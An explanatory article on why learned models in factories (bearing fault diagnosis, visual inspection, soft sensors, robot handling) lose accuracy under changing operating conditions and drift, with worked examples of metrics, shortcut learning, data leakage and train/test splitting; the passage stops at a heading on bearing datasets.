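# Robustness of industrial AI to changing operating conditions, and how its reliability is assessed under drift

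## Learned models in factories and the conditions they meet

Industrial AI is the use of artificial intelligence in factories and process plants to help people look after machines, inspect products, estimate quality and guide robots. Much of it consists of learned models, whose rules nobody writes by hand. Engineers collect examples, such as photographs of parts with an inspector's verdict on each, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program's outputs match the verdicts. The method works as long as the data in use resemble the examples. In a plant they often stop doing so, because operating conditions, meaning physical circumstances such as load, speed, temperature, lighting, material and product variant, keep changing. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025) attributes the decline of conventional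 learned fault diagnosis on machines that run under several conditions to this continuous variation. A difference between training data and the data in use is called distribution shift.

### Four uses and what their errors cost

Condition monitoring means judging a machine's health from signals such as vibration, sound, current or temperature. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that makes kraftliner, the strong paper on the outside of cardboard boxes. Accelerometers on the bearing housings of its rollers record vibration. A monitoring system computes features from the recordings, such as the vibration at frequencies typical of a damaged bearing, and raises an alarm when a feature crosses a threshold. Analysts set these thresholds by hand, but a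 learned model can set them instead, or go further and identify the fault. A missed fault can lead to a broken bearing and an unplanned stop. False alarms are common and take up analysts' time. According to Löwenmark and colleagues, systems of this kind catch most faults, but fewer than 20% of their alarms are informative. Faulty cables and sensors set off some of the rest.

Visual inspection systems judge the quality of parts from photographs. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system under development for inspecting the printing on the chassis of Philips electric shavers. One model isolates the chassis in the image. A second, an anomaly detector, has learned what normal parts look like from 50 images of good ones, and it scores each new part by how far it departs from them. Parts with a low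 score pass. A classifier sorts the rest into fingerprints, smudges and interrupted print, because each defect has a different cause earlier in production, and it refers doubtful cases to a person. A false accept lets a defective part continue down the line. A false reject wastes a good part, and frequent false rejects also erode operators' confidence in the system, as *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) notes. An operator who no longer trusts the rejects may overrule a correct one.

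Some qualities are slow or expensive to measure, so a soft sensor estimates them from quantities that the plant already measures. Chip makers call this virtual metrology. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) examines a soft sensor at the chemical company Merck, for a product that chip makers use. It estimates one quality value of the finished batch from environmental data and laboratory values for the raw-material lots in stock. Staff get the estimate before production starts, so they can pick a combination of lots that should produce a good batch. If the estimate is wrong, they pick a bad combination and find out only after the batch is made.

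Robot handling differs from the other uses because the model's output is a movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, Google DeepMind, 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into commands for a robot's arms and hands. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reported on a trial of the model on working Mercedes-Benz lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sequenced containers, with a success rate of 96%. A bracket in the wrong slot can delay the line or end up in the wrong car, and the robot's moving arms can injure someone.

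### How engineers count errors

Because a missed defect and a false alarm cost different amounts, a single percentage of correct answers is of little use to an engineer. The usual metrics measure the two errors separately, and they are only meaningful when calculated on examples that were not used to build the model. Developers with 1,000 labelled photographs might therefore fit the model to 600 (the training data), use 200 to choose between versions and settings (the validation data), and keep 200 for one final measurement (the test data). How they divide the examples matters a great deal, because information from the test data that gets into training, known as data leakage, inflates the score.

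Suppose a camera inspects 1,000 parts, of which 20 are defective. It rejects 30, and 15 of those really are defective.

- Precision is the share of rejects that deserved it: 15 out of 30, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of defects that the camera caught: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.60.

The camera made 20 mistakes in all, so its accuracy is 98%. A camera that passed every single part would also reach 98%.

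Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. A bearing classifier with an F1 of 0.95 on healthy bearings, 0.90 on inner-ring faults and 0.40 on outer-ring faults has a macro-F1 of 0.75. If 90% of the bearings are healthy and the rest are split evenly between the two faults, an average weighted by frequency is 0.92, which largely hides the poor score on outer-ring faults.

Many models give each part a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a part counts as defective. AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, measures how well the scores separate defective parts from good ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two defective parts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good parts score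 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the defective part scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Even when the AUROC is high, someone still has to choose a threshold, and that choice trades missed defects against false alarms. Filters applied to the model's output involve the same trade-off. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* describes a case in which a second classifier, added to remove false positives, raised F1 from 46% to 78%, but it warns that too strict a filter will also remove genuine defects. *Flow Mismatching* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, recommends choosing the threshold for each application and checking it under representative operating conditions.

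Soft sensors output a number, so a natural way to judge them is to compare their error with what the process can tolerate. Plants can base this comparison on their existing control limits, the bounds outside which they treat a process as out of control. These usually lie three standard deviations either side of the process mean. If a liquid's viscosity averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limits are 48.5 and 51.5, and the range between them is 3. The limits in a customer's specification are separate and often wider. Gao and colleagues divide each prediction error by the range between the control limits. They call an error of up to a quarter of the range good, which is 0.75 units in the example. They call an error of more than half the range poor, because a batch predicted to be at the centre could then be outside the limits. They also found that a model can follow the general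 course of the quality value and still be nearly useless as a warning. Their point predictions had a recall of only 1.9%, meaning that they identified 1.9% of the batches that went out of control.

### What changes, and how fast

All these numbers describe the data they were calculated from. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) collects from earlier work the changes that can make a factory's data drift away from a model's training data. The table sorts the main ones by how quickly they usually happen and adds load and speed, which vary fastest.

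| Pace | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Load, speed | A conveyor motor runs full, then empty |
| Hours | Operators, time of day, hall temperature | The night shift sets up a machine in its own way |
| Days to weeks | Tool wear, raw-material lots | A cutting edge dulls until someone replaces the tool |
| Months to years | Seasons, sensor ageing, machine wear | A gas sensor responds more weakly than when it was new |
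| From one moment to the next | Supplier, product, maintenance state, recalibration, factory layout | A supplier moves production to another site |

Maintenance that improves a machine can make a model's predictions worse. A model trained only on data from a worn machine has no examples of the signals a freshly overhauled one produces. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from chip production, lists maintenance as a cause of abrupt shifts, along with process adjustments and sensor calibration. Ageing equipment causes slow shifts.

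### Kinds of shift

It helps to separate what has changed statistically from how quickly it changed. If x is the model's input and y is the correct output, then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, p(y) how often each output is the correct one, and p(y given x) how likely each output is to be correct for a given input.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y given x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker and have less contrast, but what counts as a scratch does not change.

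Concept drift is a change over time in p(y given x), the relation between input and correct output. For example, if a customer tightens the standard for scratches, a photograph correctly labelled "good" in spring may need to be labelled "reject" in autumn. The photographs look the same as before, so the change can't be detected from them alone. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that detecting such a change typically requires new data with correct labels.

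A change in class frequencies is a change in p(y). In the textbook case, called label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. This alone can greatly change how often an alarm is right. Suppose a vibration pattern appears in 80% of faulty bearings and 5% of healthy ones. If 1 bearing in 100 is faulty, an alarm on that pattern is right 14% of the time. If the share of faulty bearings rises to 5 in 100 as the plant ages, the same alarm is right 46% of the time, although neither the model nor the way faulty bearings vibrate has changed. The change in p(y) has also changed p(y given x), so these categories of drift overlap. For a soft sensor, which outputs a number, the counterpart is a change in the range of values. In one of the chip data sets of Choi and colleagues, the measured quantity moved towards higher values from month to month.

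In real cases, it is seldom clear which kind of drift has occurred. During the five years of the Merck data, a raw-material vendor changed production sites, and about 30% of the roughly 1,200 batches date from after the move. When Gao and colleagues plotted the material values, the batches from before and after formed two clusters with hardly any overlap, which shows that the input distribution, p(x), changed. They conclude that the relation between materials and product changed as well. It may have, but the larger prediction errors they saw without retraining don't prove it, because a model that has to extrapolate to materials outside its training data will make errors even if the chemistry is the same.

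Papers use the terms for drift inconsistently. The survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven names for a change in p(y given x), among them real concept drift, conditional shift and population drift. Jourdan and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, which includes covariate shift.

Drift is distribution shift that develops over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes each drift by its start and end points and calls the distance between them its width. Sudden drift has a width of zero, as when a plant switches supplier sites from one day to the next. In gradual drift, strictly defined, old and new conditions alternate for a while, as when a plant uses up old stock between new deliveries. Slow, continuous change, such as tool wear, is incremental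 drift, though many engineers call both gradual. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, such as summer humidity or a product that the line makes every third week. Old data then become useful again, which is a reason to keep them.

### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

People often use these words interchangeably, and much disappointment with industrial models comes from confusing their meanings.

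A test accuracy applies to one model and one set of data, and how informative it is depends on how many cases the set holds and where they come from. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues report a best three-class accuracy of 83% on real shaver defects, with an AUROC of 0.977, but the test used only 24 images, so each image changes the accuracy by about four points. 凤凰网 noted that Google disclosed neither the number of attempts nor the duration for the robot at Mercedes-Benz. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to nearly 100%, or 960 in 1,000, which would narrow the range to roughly 95% to 97%.

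Robustness is how well performance holds up across different conditions, so testing it requires a list of those conditions. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, propose that developers first declare an operating range, the set of conditions in which the model should work. Developers then draw up realistic stress scenarios, such as particular machines, batches or sensor faults, and compute every metric for each scenario to find where the model performs worst. A fault classifier that averages 97% accuracy over four motor speeds may score 99% at three of them and 91% at the fourth, so a plant that runs mostly at the fourth speed would get about 91% accuracy.

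A model is reliable if its performance lasts during use. Robustness doesn't guarantee this, because a model can pass every scenario its developers thought of and then fail as its sensors age. Robustness isn't strictly necessary either, since a fragile model may work for years on a machine that always runs at the same speed and has well-maintained sensors.

Jourdan and colleagues measured how model accuracy changed over time on data from an industrial test rig in San Diego, where 16 gas sensors recorded 13,910 runs over 36 months. They trained the kinds of model most common in manufacturing, from decision trees to neural networks, to identify which of six gases was present. They used a random half of the data from the first ten months for training and the other half for validation, then tested the models on the remaining 26 months. Every model's accuracy fell strongly over the test period.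 Validation could not reveal this decline because its data came from the same months as the training data. However, these results come from a test rig, and a plant would normally recalibrate its sensors at some point in three years.

Choi and colleagues used wafer data from an etching step in actual chip production. They divided the data strictly by date, using the first 25% of wafers for training, the next 5% for validation, the next 10% for testing, and the last 60% to represent later use. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the measured values that a model accounts for. A score of zero is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. On the smaller data set, with 899 wafers, a linear model without updates scored 0.13 on the test wafers and −0.60 on the later ones, while its typical error grew more than sevenfold. On the larger set, with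 5,798 wafers, the same kind of model had already failed on the test wafers, scoring −0.48. A neural network without updates scored 0.04 in both periods on the larger set, which is stable but too low to be of much use to an engineer.

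## How a change in conditions produces errors

Some changes in a plant alter a model's inputs, and others alter the correct output for the same inputs. The two kinds need different fixes. Recalibrating a sensor, for example, will not help if the tool is worn.

### Speed

A rolling bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that usually stands still, and balls or rollers in between. If the outer ring has a pit, every ball that rolls over it causes a small knock. *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (2025), a paper on diagnosing induction motors, gives the rate of these knocks, which in slightly different symbols is

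outer-ring fault frequency = (n/2) × f × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

Here n is the number of balls, f the shaft speed in revolutions per second, d the ball diameter, D the diameter of the circle on which the ball centres lie, and φ the angle at which the balls press on the rings. The balls travel around the shaft at a little under half its speed, and all n cross the pit on each circuit.

With nine balls, d/D = 0.2 and φ = 0, the fault frequency is 3.6 times the shaft frequency. At 1,500 rpm the shaft turns 25 times a second, so the knocks come at 90 Hz. At 900 rpm they come at 54 Hz. A model trained only at 1,500 rpm may have learned to treat a peak at 90 Hz as the sign of a damaged outer ring. At 900 rpm it would then find no such peak and classify the damaged bearing as healthy. It can also mistake an inner-ring fault for an outer-ring one. For a pit on the inner ring, the minus sign in the formula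 becomes a plus, so the fault frequency is 5.4 times the shaft frequency, which is also 90 Hz at 1,000 rpm.

The obvious remedy is to divide every frequency by the shaft frequency, so that the outer-ring fault appears at 3.6 whatever the speed. *Correcting Domain Shifts in Electric Motor Vibration Data for Unseen Operating Conditions* (Wheat, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) does this by adjusting the length of the recording so that it always covers four shaft revolutions. At the paper's sampling rate of 48,000 readings a second, that takes 7,680 readings at 1,500 rpm and 12,800 at 900 rpm. The points of the resulting spectrum are a quarter of the shaft frequency apart at both speeds, so the fault always falls between the 14th and 15th points.

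Rescaling needs an accurate shaft speed. *Severity Classification of Rotor Inter-Turn Short Circuits Using Eddy-Current Vibration Signals* (2026) estimates it from how often the signal repeats, to avoid picking the wrong peak in the spectrum. If the estimate is 5% too low, the fault appears at 3.79 times the shaft speed instead of 3.6, and the error is larger at higher multiples.

Even with a perfect speed reading, rescaling has two problems. The first is that machines ring when struck at natural frequencies, or resonances, that depend on mass and stiffness rather than speed. A resonance at 1,000 Hz is 40 times the shaft frequency at 1,500 rpm and 67 times at 900 rpm, so rescaling shifts a peak that had not moved. The second is that bearing faults mix these fixed frequencies with ones that depend on speed. As *Low-Power Analog Processing for Sensing Applications* explains, the knocks modulate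 the machine's resonances, which produces peaks that are multiples of neither frequency. In the example, they would lie at 910 and 1,090 Hz at the higher speed, and at 946 and 1,054 Hz at the lower one. Neither the original scale nor the rescaled one lines them up. Engineers can get around this by analysing the signal's envelope, the rise and fall of the ringing, which follows the rate of the knocks.

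The other problem is amplitude, since vibration generally gets stronger as a shaft turns faster. A damaged bearing at low speed may therefore vibrate less than a healthy one at high speed. Wheat and colleagues correct each point of the rescaled spectrum with a quadratic formula in speed and load, fitted only to healthy bearings. They tested the whole method, including the envelope, on a belt-starter generator, an electric motor that starts a car's engine and then charges its battery. The test used three healthy and three damaged bearings at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 rpm. The training data excluded the bearing being tested and these combinations of speed and load. A simple classifier reached 58% accuracy on ordinary spectra and 94% with the new method. That is a large gain, but the test had only 18 cases. The new method's one error was a false alarm on a healthy bearing. The method also assumes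 a steady speed, no nearby resonance, and speeds and loads within the range of the training data.

### Sensors

Readings can also change while the machine runs as before. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) separates sensor drift, which comes from physical changes in the sensor such as ageing, from environmental drift, in which something other than the measured quantity affects the output. Temperature is a common cause. *Temperature compensation in high accuracy accelerometers using multi-sensor and machine learning methods* (2024) found that temperature altered an accelerometer's output, probably in part by warping the instrument's box and so tilting the sensors relative to gravity.

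How such a fault affects the output depends on its type:

- An offset adds a constant to every reading. If a linear soft sensor adds 0.4 viscosity units per degree and the thermometer reads two degrees too high, every estimate is 0.8 units too high. With the viscosity limits used as an example earlier, 48.5 and 51.5, that is already more than a quarter of the permitted range.
- A loss of gain shrinks every reading by the same proportion. An accelerometer that has lost 20% shows a vibration of 5 g as 4 g, which is below an alarm threshold of 4.5 g.
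- Noise adds random variation. It can bury a small fault peak, or make normal data look abnormal to an anomaly detector.

Engineers can imitate all three in software to test a model before use.

Replacing a sensor can suddenly change the readings by much more than ageing does. *Multi-Fault Diagnosis Of Industrial Rotating Machines Using Data-Driven Approach* (2022), a review, recommends accelerometers that give 10 millivolts per g for strong vibration and 100 millivolts per g for weaker vibration. If a technician swaps one type for the other and forgets to change the conversion setting, every reading is wrong by a factor of ten. Removing a sensor and putting it back may also change the readings. The review ranks threaded studs as the best way to attach one, followed by adhesive, magnets and hand-held probe tips. *Measurement of the intrinsic sensitivity for a single-ended accelerometer* (2025)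 states that the existing calibration method gives an accelerometer's sensitivity for only one mounting, so a calibration certificate does not establish how the sensor will respond once it is on a machine.

A fault detector can become much less accurate when the position or mounting of its sensor changes. In *Exploring Sound vs Vibration for Robust Fault Detection on Rotating Machinery*, Kiranyaz, Devecioglu and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to detect bearing faults from one accelerometer and tested it on recordings from others on the same machine. On their first machine, accuracy was 99.75% for the original sensor and between 48% and 89% for the other four. On the second, it fell from 97% to between 45% and 74%. At the worst position on the first machine, precision was 99.6% but recall was 30%, so nearly all the errors were missed faults.

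The researchers scaled every one-second recording to run from −1 to 1 before it reached the network. This removes differences in gain and offset, so a loss of gain can't explain the drop, and the shape of the vibration must have differed. They suspect the mounting, because sensors close to each other gave very different results, but the experiment can't separate the effect of mounting from that of position. A plant that puts a sensor back on the same stud should expect a smaller drop.

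### Process

Tool wear, changes in raw materials and maintenance can cause concept drift, meaning that the correct prediction for the same readings changes. For example, a soft sensor may estimate the diameter of turned shafts from the position of the lathe's tool holder. When the cutting edge has worn back by 0.05 mm, the shaft comes out 0.1 mm thicker than the sensor estimates. If engineers correct the model for this wear, it will overestimate the diameter by 0.1 mm once an operator fits a new edge.

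Nothing about the physics of cutting has changed here. The model is missing an input, the state of the edge, and the relation between the inputs it does have and the diameter depends on that missing one. If z stands for the missing quantity, then

p(y given x) = sum over all z of p(y given x and z) × p(z given x)

so a change in how often each z occurs changes the left-hand side, even when p(y given x and z) is fixed.

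*An Industry 4.0 example* (2022) describes a case from the mass production of steel parts. Cracks appeared in the press, and staff took the coil of steel out of production, right after the steel's estimated properties left the specification. Other departures from the specification caused no reported fault, so the researchers concluded that bad steel raises the risk of a fault without always causing one. If, at a given press setting, 1% of parts from good coils crack and 10% of parts from bad coils do, the overall crack rate is 1.9% when a tenth of the coils are bad and 5.5% when half are. A model trained under the first condition that only receives the press settings will keep predicting 1.9% under the second. If the plant also measures the steel, as it did in this study, and feeds the measurement to the model, a worse batch of coils becomes a covariate shift instead of concept drift, and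 the model can handle it as long as its training data included enough bad coils.

Results from Choi and colleagues suggest that much of the drift in chip production can be a simple shift. Their method keeps the prediction model fixed and adds a correction to its output. The correction ignores the current wafer's sensor readings and is built mainly from recent errors, averaged for each machine and each etching chamber. On the later wafers of the smaller data set, the method scored an R² of 0.96 with the correction and −0.44 without it. Most of the error there was therefore a shift shared by wafers with a similar history, and similar readings now called for a different prediction. The process itself may not have changed, because a sensor with an offset would cause the same kind of error. On the larger data set, the correction raised R² only from −0.59 to 0.21, so the drift there was more complicated.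 The method also had an advantage in these tests because it received the true value of every wafer right after predicting it, while chip plants typically measure only a sample.

### Defect frequency

In the earlier bearing example, a larger share of alarms were correct because faults had become more common. That share falls when defects become rarer. Suppose an inspection model rejects 95% of defective parts (its recall) and 5% of good parts (its false positive rate). If 1% of parts are defective, then in a batch of 10,000 the model rejects 95 of the 100 defective parts and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 95 of the 590 rejected parts, about 16%, are defective.

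Now the plant improves its process until only 0.1% of parts are defective. The model rejects nine or ten of the 10 defective parts and about 500 good ones, so about 2% of the alarms are real. Its recall and false positive rate have not changed, but operators will probably conclude that the model has deteriorated. To bring the share of real alarms back to 16%, the engineers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.5%. In general, with recall r, false positive rate a and defect share q, the share of real alarms is rq / (rq + a(1 − q)).

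The same arithmetic applies to published test results, because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of defects than a production line does. The final version of the system in *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* caught all 104 defective parts in its test and rejected 30 of about 276 good ones, so 78% of its rejects were correct. At the same error rates, about 8.5% of rejects would be correct on a line where 1% of parts are defective, and less than 1% would be correct where 0.1% are defective. The paper also reports false rejects per 1,000 good parts, which fell from 576 to 109 when the researchers added rules based on the plant's acceptance criteria. This number is more useful to a buyer because it does not depend on the proportion of defective parts in the test set.

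Ratios this poor are normal on real production lines. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, use data from the optical inspection of circuit boards. About 99% of the solder joints that the machine flagged were good, but someone still has to check each one. *A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection* (2023) argues that the false positive rate generally determines whether automated inspection pays, because manual work saved depends on it.

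### Shortcuts

Training favors any feature that separates the classes in the training data, whether or not it has to do with the fault. In what researchers call shortcut learning, the model may rely on a feature that merely accompanied the fault and fail as soon as the two stop occurring together.

*Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated how a change in speed can produce errors, using a high-speed press that forms sheet metal. A force sensor recorded each stroke. The team produced defects by changing the stiffness of the springs that hold the sheet down, which made the parts tear. The speed of the press did not affect quality, but it did change friction and the recorded forces. In the training data, all good parts came from slow runs of 80 to 150 strokes a minute, and all defective parts from fast runs of 175 to 225. In the test data, the speeds were swapped.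 A neural network reached an average accuracy of 66% on the test data, against 95% when the training data contained both classes at the same speeds. A model that used speed alone would have got nearly every test part wrong, so this one had evidently learned something about the defect as well. The data were arranged this way on purpose, but a plant could do the same by accident, for example by recording normal operation during a slow start-up phase and faults later at full speed.

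A classifier can learn to rely on sensor drift instead of the property it is meant to detect. In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) examined recordings of ten gases that other researchers had made in a wind tunnel over 16 months. A classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second of each recording, about 20 seconds before any gas was released. The original team had recorded the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart, and the sensors had drifted in the meantime. The sensors' resting values therefore indicated when a recording was made, and so which gas was used. At least 17 publications had used the data to test gas classification. Accuracy was only slightly above 60% on a subset of three gases that drift affected less, after subtracting each sensor's resting value. Guessing would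 give 33%.

A change in conditions can also cause errors in anomaly detectors, even though they learn only from normal examples. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a simple detector that scores each product photograph by comparing it with photographs of good products, pixel by pixel, and adding up the squared differences. It detected defects well, but a good part of its score came from fine image detail unrelated to the defects. The researchers then switched to image-shrinking software that smooths the photographs properly, a change that alters them far less than new lighting can. This improved image quality but removed the irrelevant detail, so all scores fell and more defective products ended up below the unchanged threshold. The share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. A more sophisticated detector, PatchCore, also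 got noticeably worse.

Training can settle on a shortcut even when the real signal is also in the data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a small two-layer network. In its model, the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone, while a simpler feature happens to agree with the answer. The simpler feature competes with the true signal during training and eventually suppresses it, and it inevitably dominates when the accidental correlation is at its strongest. One intuitive explanation is that once the shortcut fits the training data, few errors remain from which the network could learn anything else. Networks in factories are larger and their data messier, so the proof shows a mechanism but does not predict how often it will occur.

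### Confident and wrong

Many models can give high confidence scores to unfamiliar data, because their confidence measures how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. An input can be far from that boundary without resembling anything in the training data.

Suppose a classifier turns a vibration level x into a score s = 4(x − 1) and the score into a fault probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). It was trained on readings from 0 to 2. A healthy bearing that reads 0.4 gets a fault probability of 8%. Then someone installs a sensor ten times as sensitive without updating the conversion setting. The same bearing now reads 4, twice the highest value in training, and the model gives it a fault probability of 99.999%.

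Jourdan and colleagues compared models' confidence with their accuracy in a test on ageing gas sensors. The two matched well for every kind of model in the first ten months, but much less well over the next 26. The match held up best for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The researchers suggest this may be because the trees disagree more on unfamiliar data, which lowers their joint confidence.

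### Errors that the model's own decisions hide

A plant can miss these errors because the model's decisions often determine which parts anyone checks again. If the plant scraps rejected parts unchecked, it never finds out how many were good. Checking only the rejects would catch those mistakes, but not the defective parts the model accepted.

*Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) describes a circuit-board line where an optical inspection machine flags suspicious solder joints. One operator checks the flagged joints, and a second uses a microscope to examine those the first called bad. Engineers can calculate the machine's precision from the operators' labels, but not its recall, because defects the machine passed have no label. They also can't tell from the labels when the first operator passed a defective joint.

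Pfab and Rothering trained models to take over part of the first operator's work by dismissing false alarms. They aimed to dismiss at least 40% of the false alarms while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects. Two models met both targets on average in testing, but on later data from the same line they let through 5% to 15% of the defects. The researchers could see this only because people had checked every flagged joint in the historical data. In use, nobody would check the joints a model dismissed, because the model is meant to save that work, so the extra defects would go unnoticed at this stage.

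Maintenance can distort the data on failures. When staff replace a bearing because a model predicts it will fail, a false alarm looks just like a prevented failure unless someone examines the old bearing. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) points out that replacement on a fixed schedule also distorts the data. Suppose equal numbers of bearings would last 6, 10, 14 and 18 months, and the plant replaces all survivors after 12. The plant sees failures only at 6 and 10 months, so it calculates an average life of 8 months, when the true average is 12. A planner who trusts that figure will shorten the interval, and the records will then include even fewer long lives. The paper corrects for this with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method from survival analysis, which counts the survivors as bearings that lasted at least 12 months.

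For inspection, the remedy is to check some of the parts that the model passes. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a system for inspecting a particle detector's silicon sensors, in which the inspector sees every image that the model flags plus 10% of those it judges normal. The extra images help to find missed defects and keep the inspector alert, because someone who sees only flagged images tends to agree with all of them. However, rare errors take a long time to show up. If the model has passed 20 defective parts, a random 10% check will find two on average and has a 12% chance of finding none.

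## How test data are separated from training data

A test score predicts performance in a plant well only if the test data differ from the training data about as much as the plant's future data will. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) sets out this principle for medicine. If both the training and the test data include recordings from the same patient, a model can score well by recognising the patient instead of the illness. The same can happen with bearings, because small differences in manufacture and mounting give each one its own pattern of vibration. A model trained on recordings from a faulty bearing can correctly label other recordings from it by recognising the bearing instead of the fault.

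If the plant will use the model on other bearings, the pattern of bearing 7 is a form of data leakage, because it raises the test score but doesn't help the model on those bearings. Information can also leak while researchers prepare the data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens: scaling readings with an average taken over the whole dataset, selecting features before dividing the data, adding altered copies of recordings before dividing them, and using one test set to choose between models. Engineers can avoid all of these by dividing the data first and not using the test part until the end, but deciding where to divide the data is harder.

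### From random segments to whole machines

Researchers usually cut vibration recordings into short segments, so a ten-second recording might become ten examples. They can hold out random segments for testing, entire recordings, or all data from a certain load, bearing or machine. The table lists these choices from least to most demanding. Splitting by time comes last because it can be combined with any of the others.

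| Kept back for the test | A good score shows that the model works on |
|---|---|
| Random segments | Other moments of the recordings used in training |
| Repeated runs | The same part under the same conditions, recorded again |
| Operating conditions | The same part at a new load or speed |
| Physical parts | A replacement part in the same machine |
| Whole machines or test benches | Another machine |
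| Later dates | The same plant in the following weeks or months |

A random split of segments does not match any real use, because no plant needs a diagnosis for one second of vibration when it already has the diagnosis for the seconds before and after. The choice of split can affect the score more than the choice of model. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports that one network's accuracy on one bearing dataset varied by about 78 percentage points across three ways of splitting the data. Leakage may not explain the whole range, because one of the three methods shuffled individual readings before assembling them into segments, which scrambles the signal.

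To split the data by part, engineers need to know which part was in the machine at what time, but many plants record only the sensor's position. Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out sensors instead, if each sits close to its own bearing. But a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, so it is safer to hold out groups of nearby sensors or entire machines.

*Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) uses data from 72 machines at nine plants, split by machine. The researchers used 43 machines for training, 14 for validation and 15 for testing, and spread the plants across all three groups. The result therefore applies to new machines at plants already represented in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that it does not establish that the model would work at a new plant. That would have required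 holding out all the machines from one plant.

When there are only a few parts or machines, the score depends heavily on which ones end up in the test. Leave-one-group-out testing reduces this dependence. Engineers assign every example to a group, train on all groups except one, test on that one, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. *An Efficient Machine Learning Approach for Degradation Forecasting in AEM Water Electrolysis* (2026) uses this method to test models that forecast the ageing of devices that make hydrogen from water. Its data come from 12 experimental runs, cut into heavily overlapping windows, so a random split would put nearly identical windows in both the training and test sets. The researchers trained each model 12 times, each time on 11 runs, and averaged the 12 scores. An average can hide a poor score on one group, since eleven scores of 95% and one of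 35% still average 90%.

Validation data need to be separated from training data as carefully as test data do. In *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026), a study of predicting how long bearings will last, the researchers kept one bearing in five for the final test. But they decided when to stop training by checking the model on random windows from the other four, a step they call optimistic. The final score is still fair because the test bearings played no part in that decision, but the check may favour a version of the model that has memorised the training bearings.

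### Splits by time

A chronological split uses older data for training and newer data for testing, as Choi and colleagues did with their wafers. It is the only split in the table that tests for drift directly. Successive readings in process data are often so similar that a random split puts near-duplicates in both sets, which a chronological split prevents. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, cites experiments in which random shuffling gave substantially higher scores than a chronological split. The difference was larger when successive readings were more similar and when the windows were longer.

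Information can still cross the boundary between the training and test periods. If each example covers an hour of readings and a new one starts every minute, the last training examples share most of their readings with the first test examples. A gap of an hour between the two periods prevents this. *Cross Validation*, a guide to the scikit-lego software library, which offers such splits, explains that predictions about the future need a longer gap. If a model predicts whether a bearing will fail within 30 days, the correct answer for a recording made on 20 June is not known until 20 July. A model that goes into use on 1 July can therefore only have learned from recordings made up to 1 June, so a test that starts on 1 July should leave recordings made after 1 June out of the training data.

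Leave-one-group-out testing can also group data by date. The scikit-learn manual's page on *LeaveOneGroupOut* gives the year of collection as an example of a group. Leaving out a year tests whether a model performs well on data from an unfamiliar year. But if 2023 is left out of data from 2022 to 2024, the model trains on data from 2024, which no plant would have had in 2023.

A chronological split does not separate parts, because a bearing that stays in the machine past the boundary appears in both periods.

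### Three bearing datasets

Much of the research on bearing diagnosis relies on a few public datasets, and their design limits which splits are possible.
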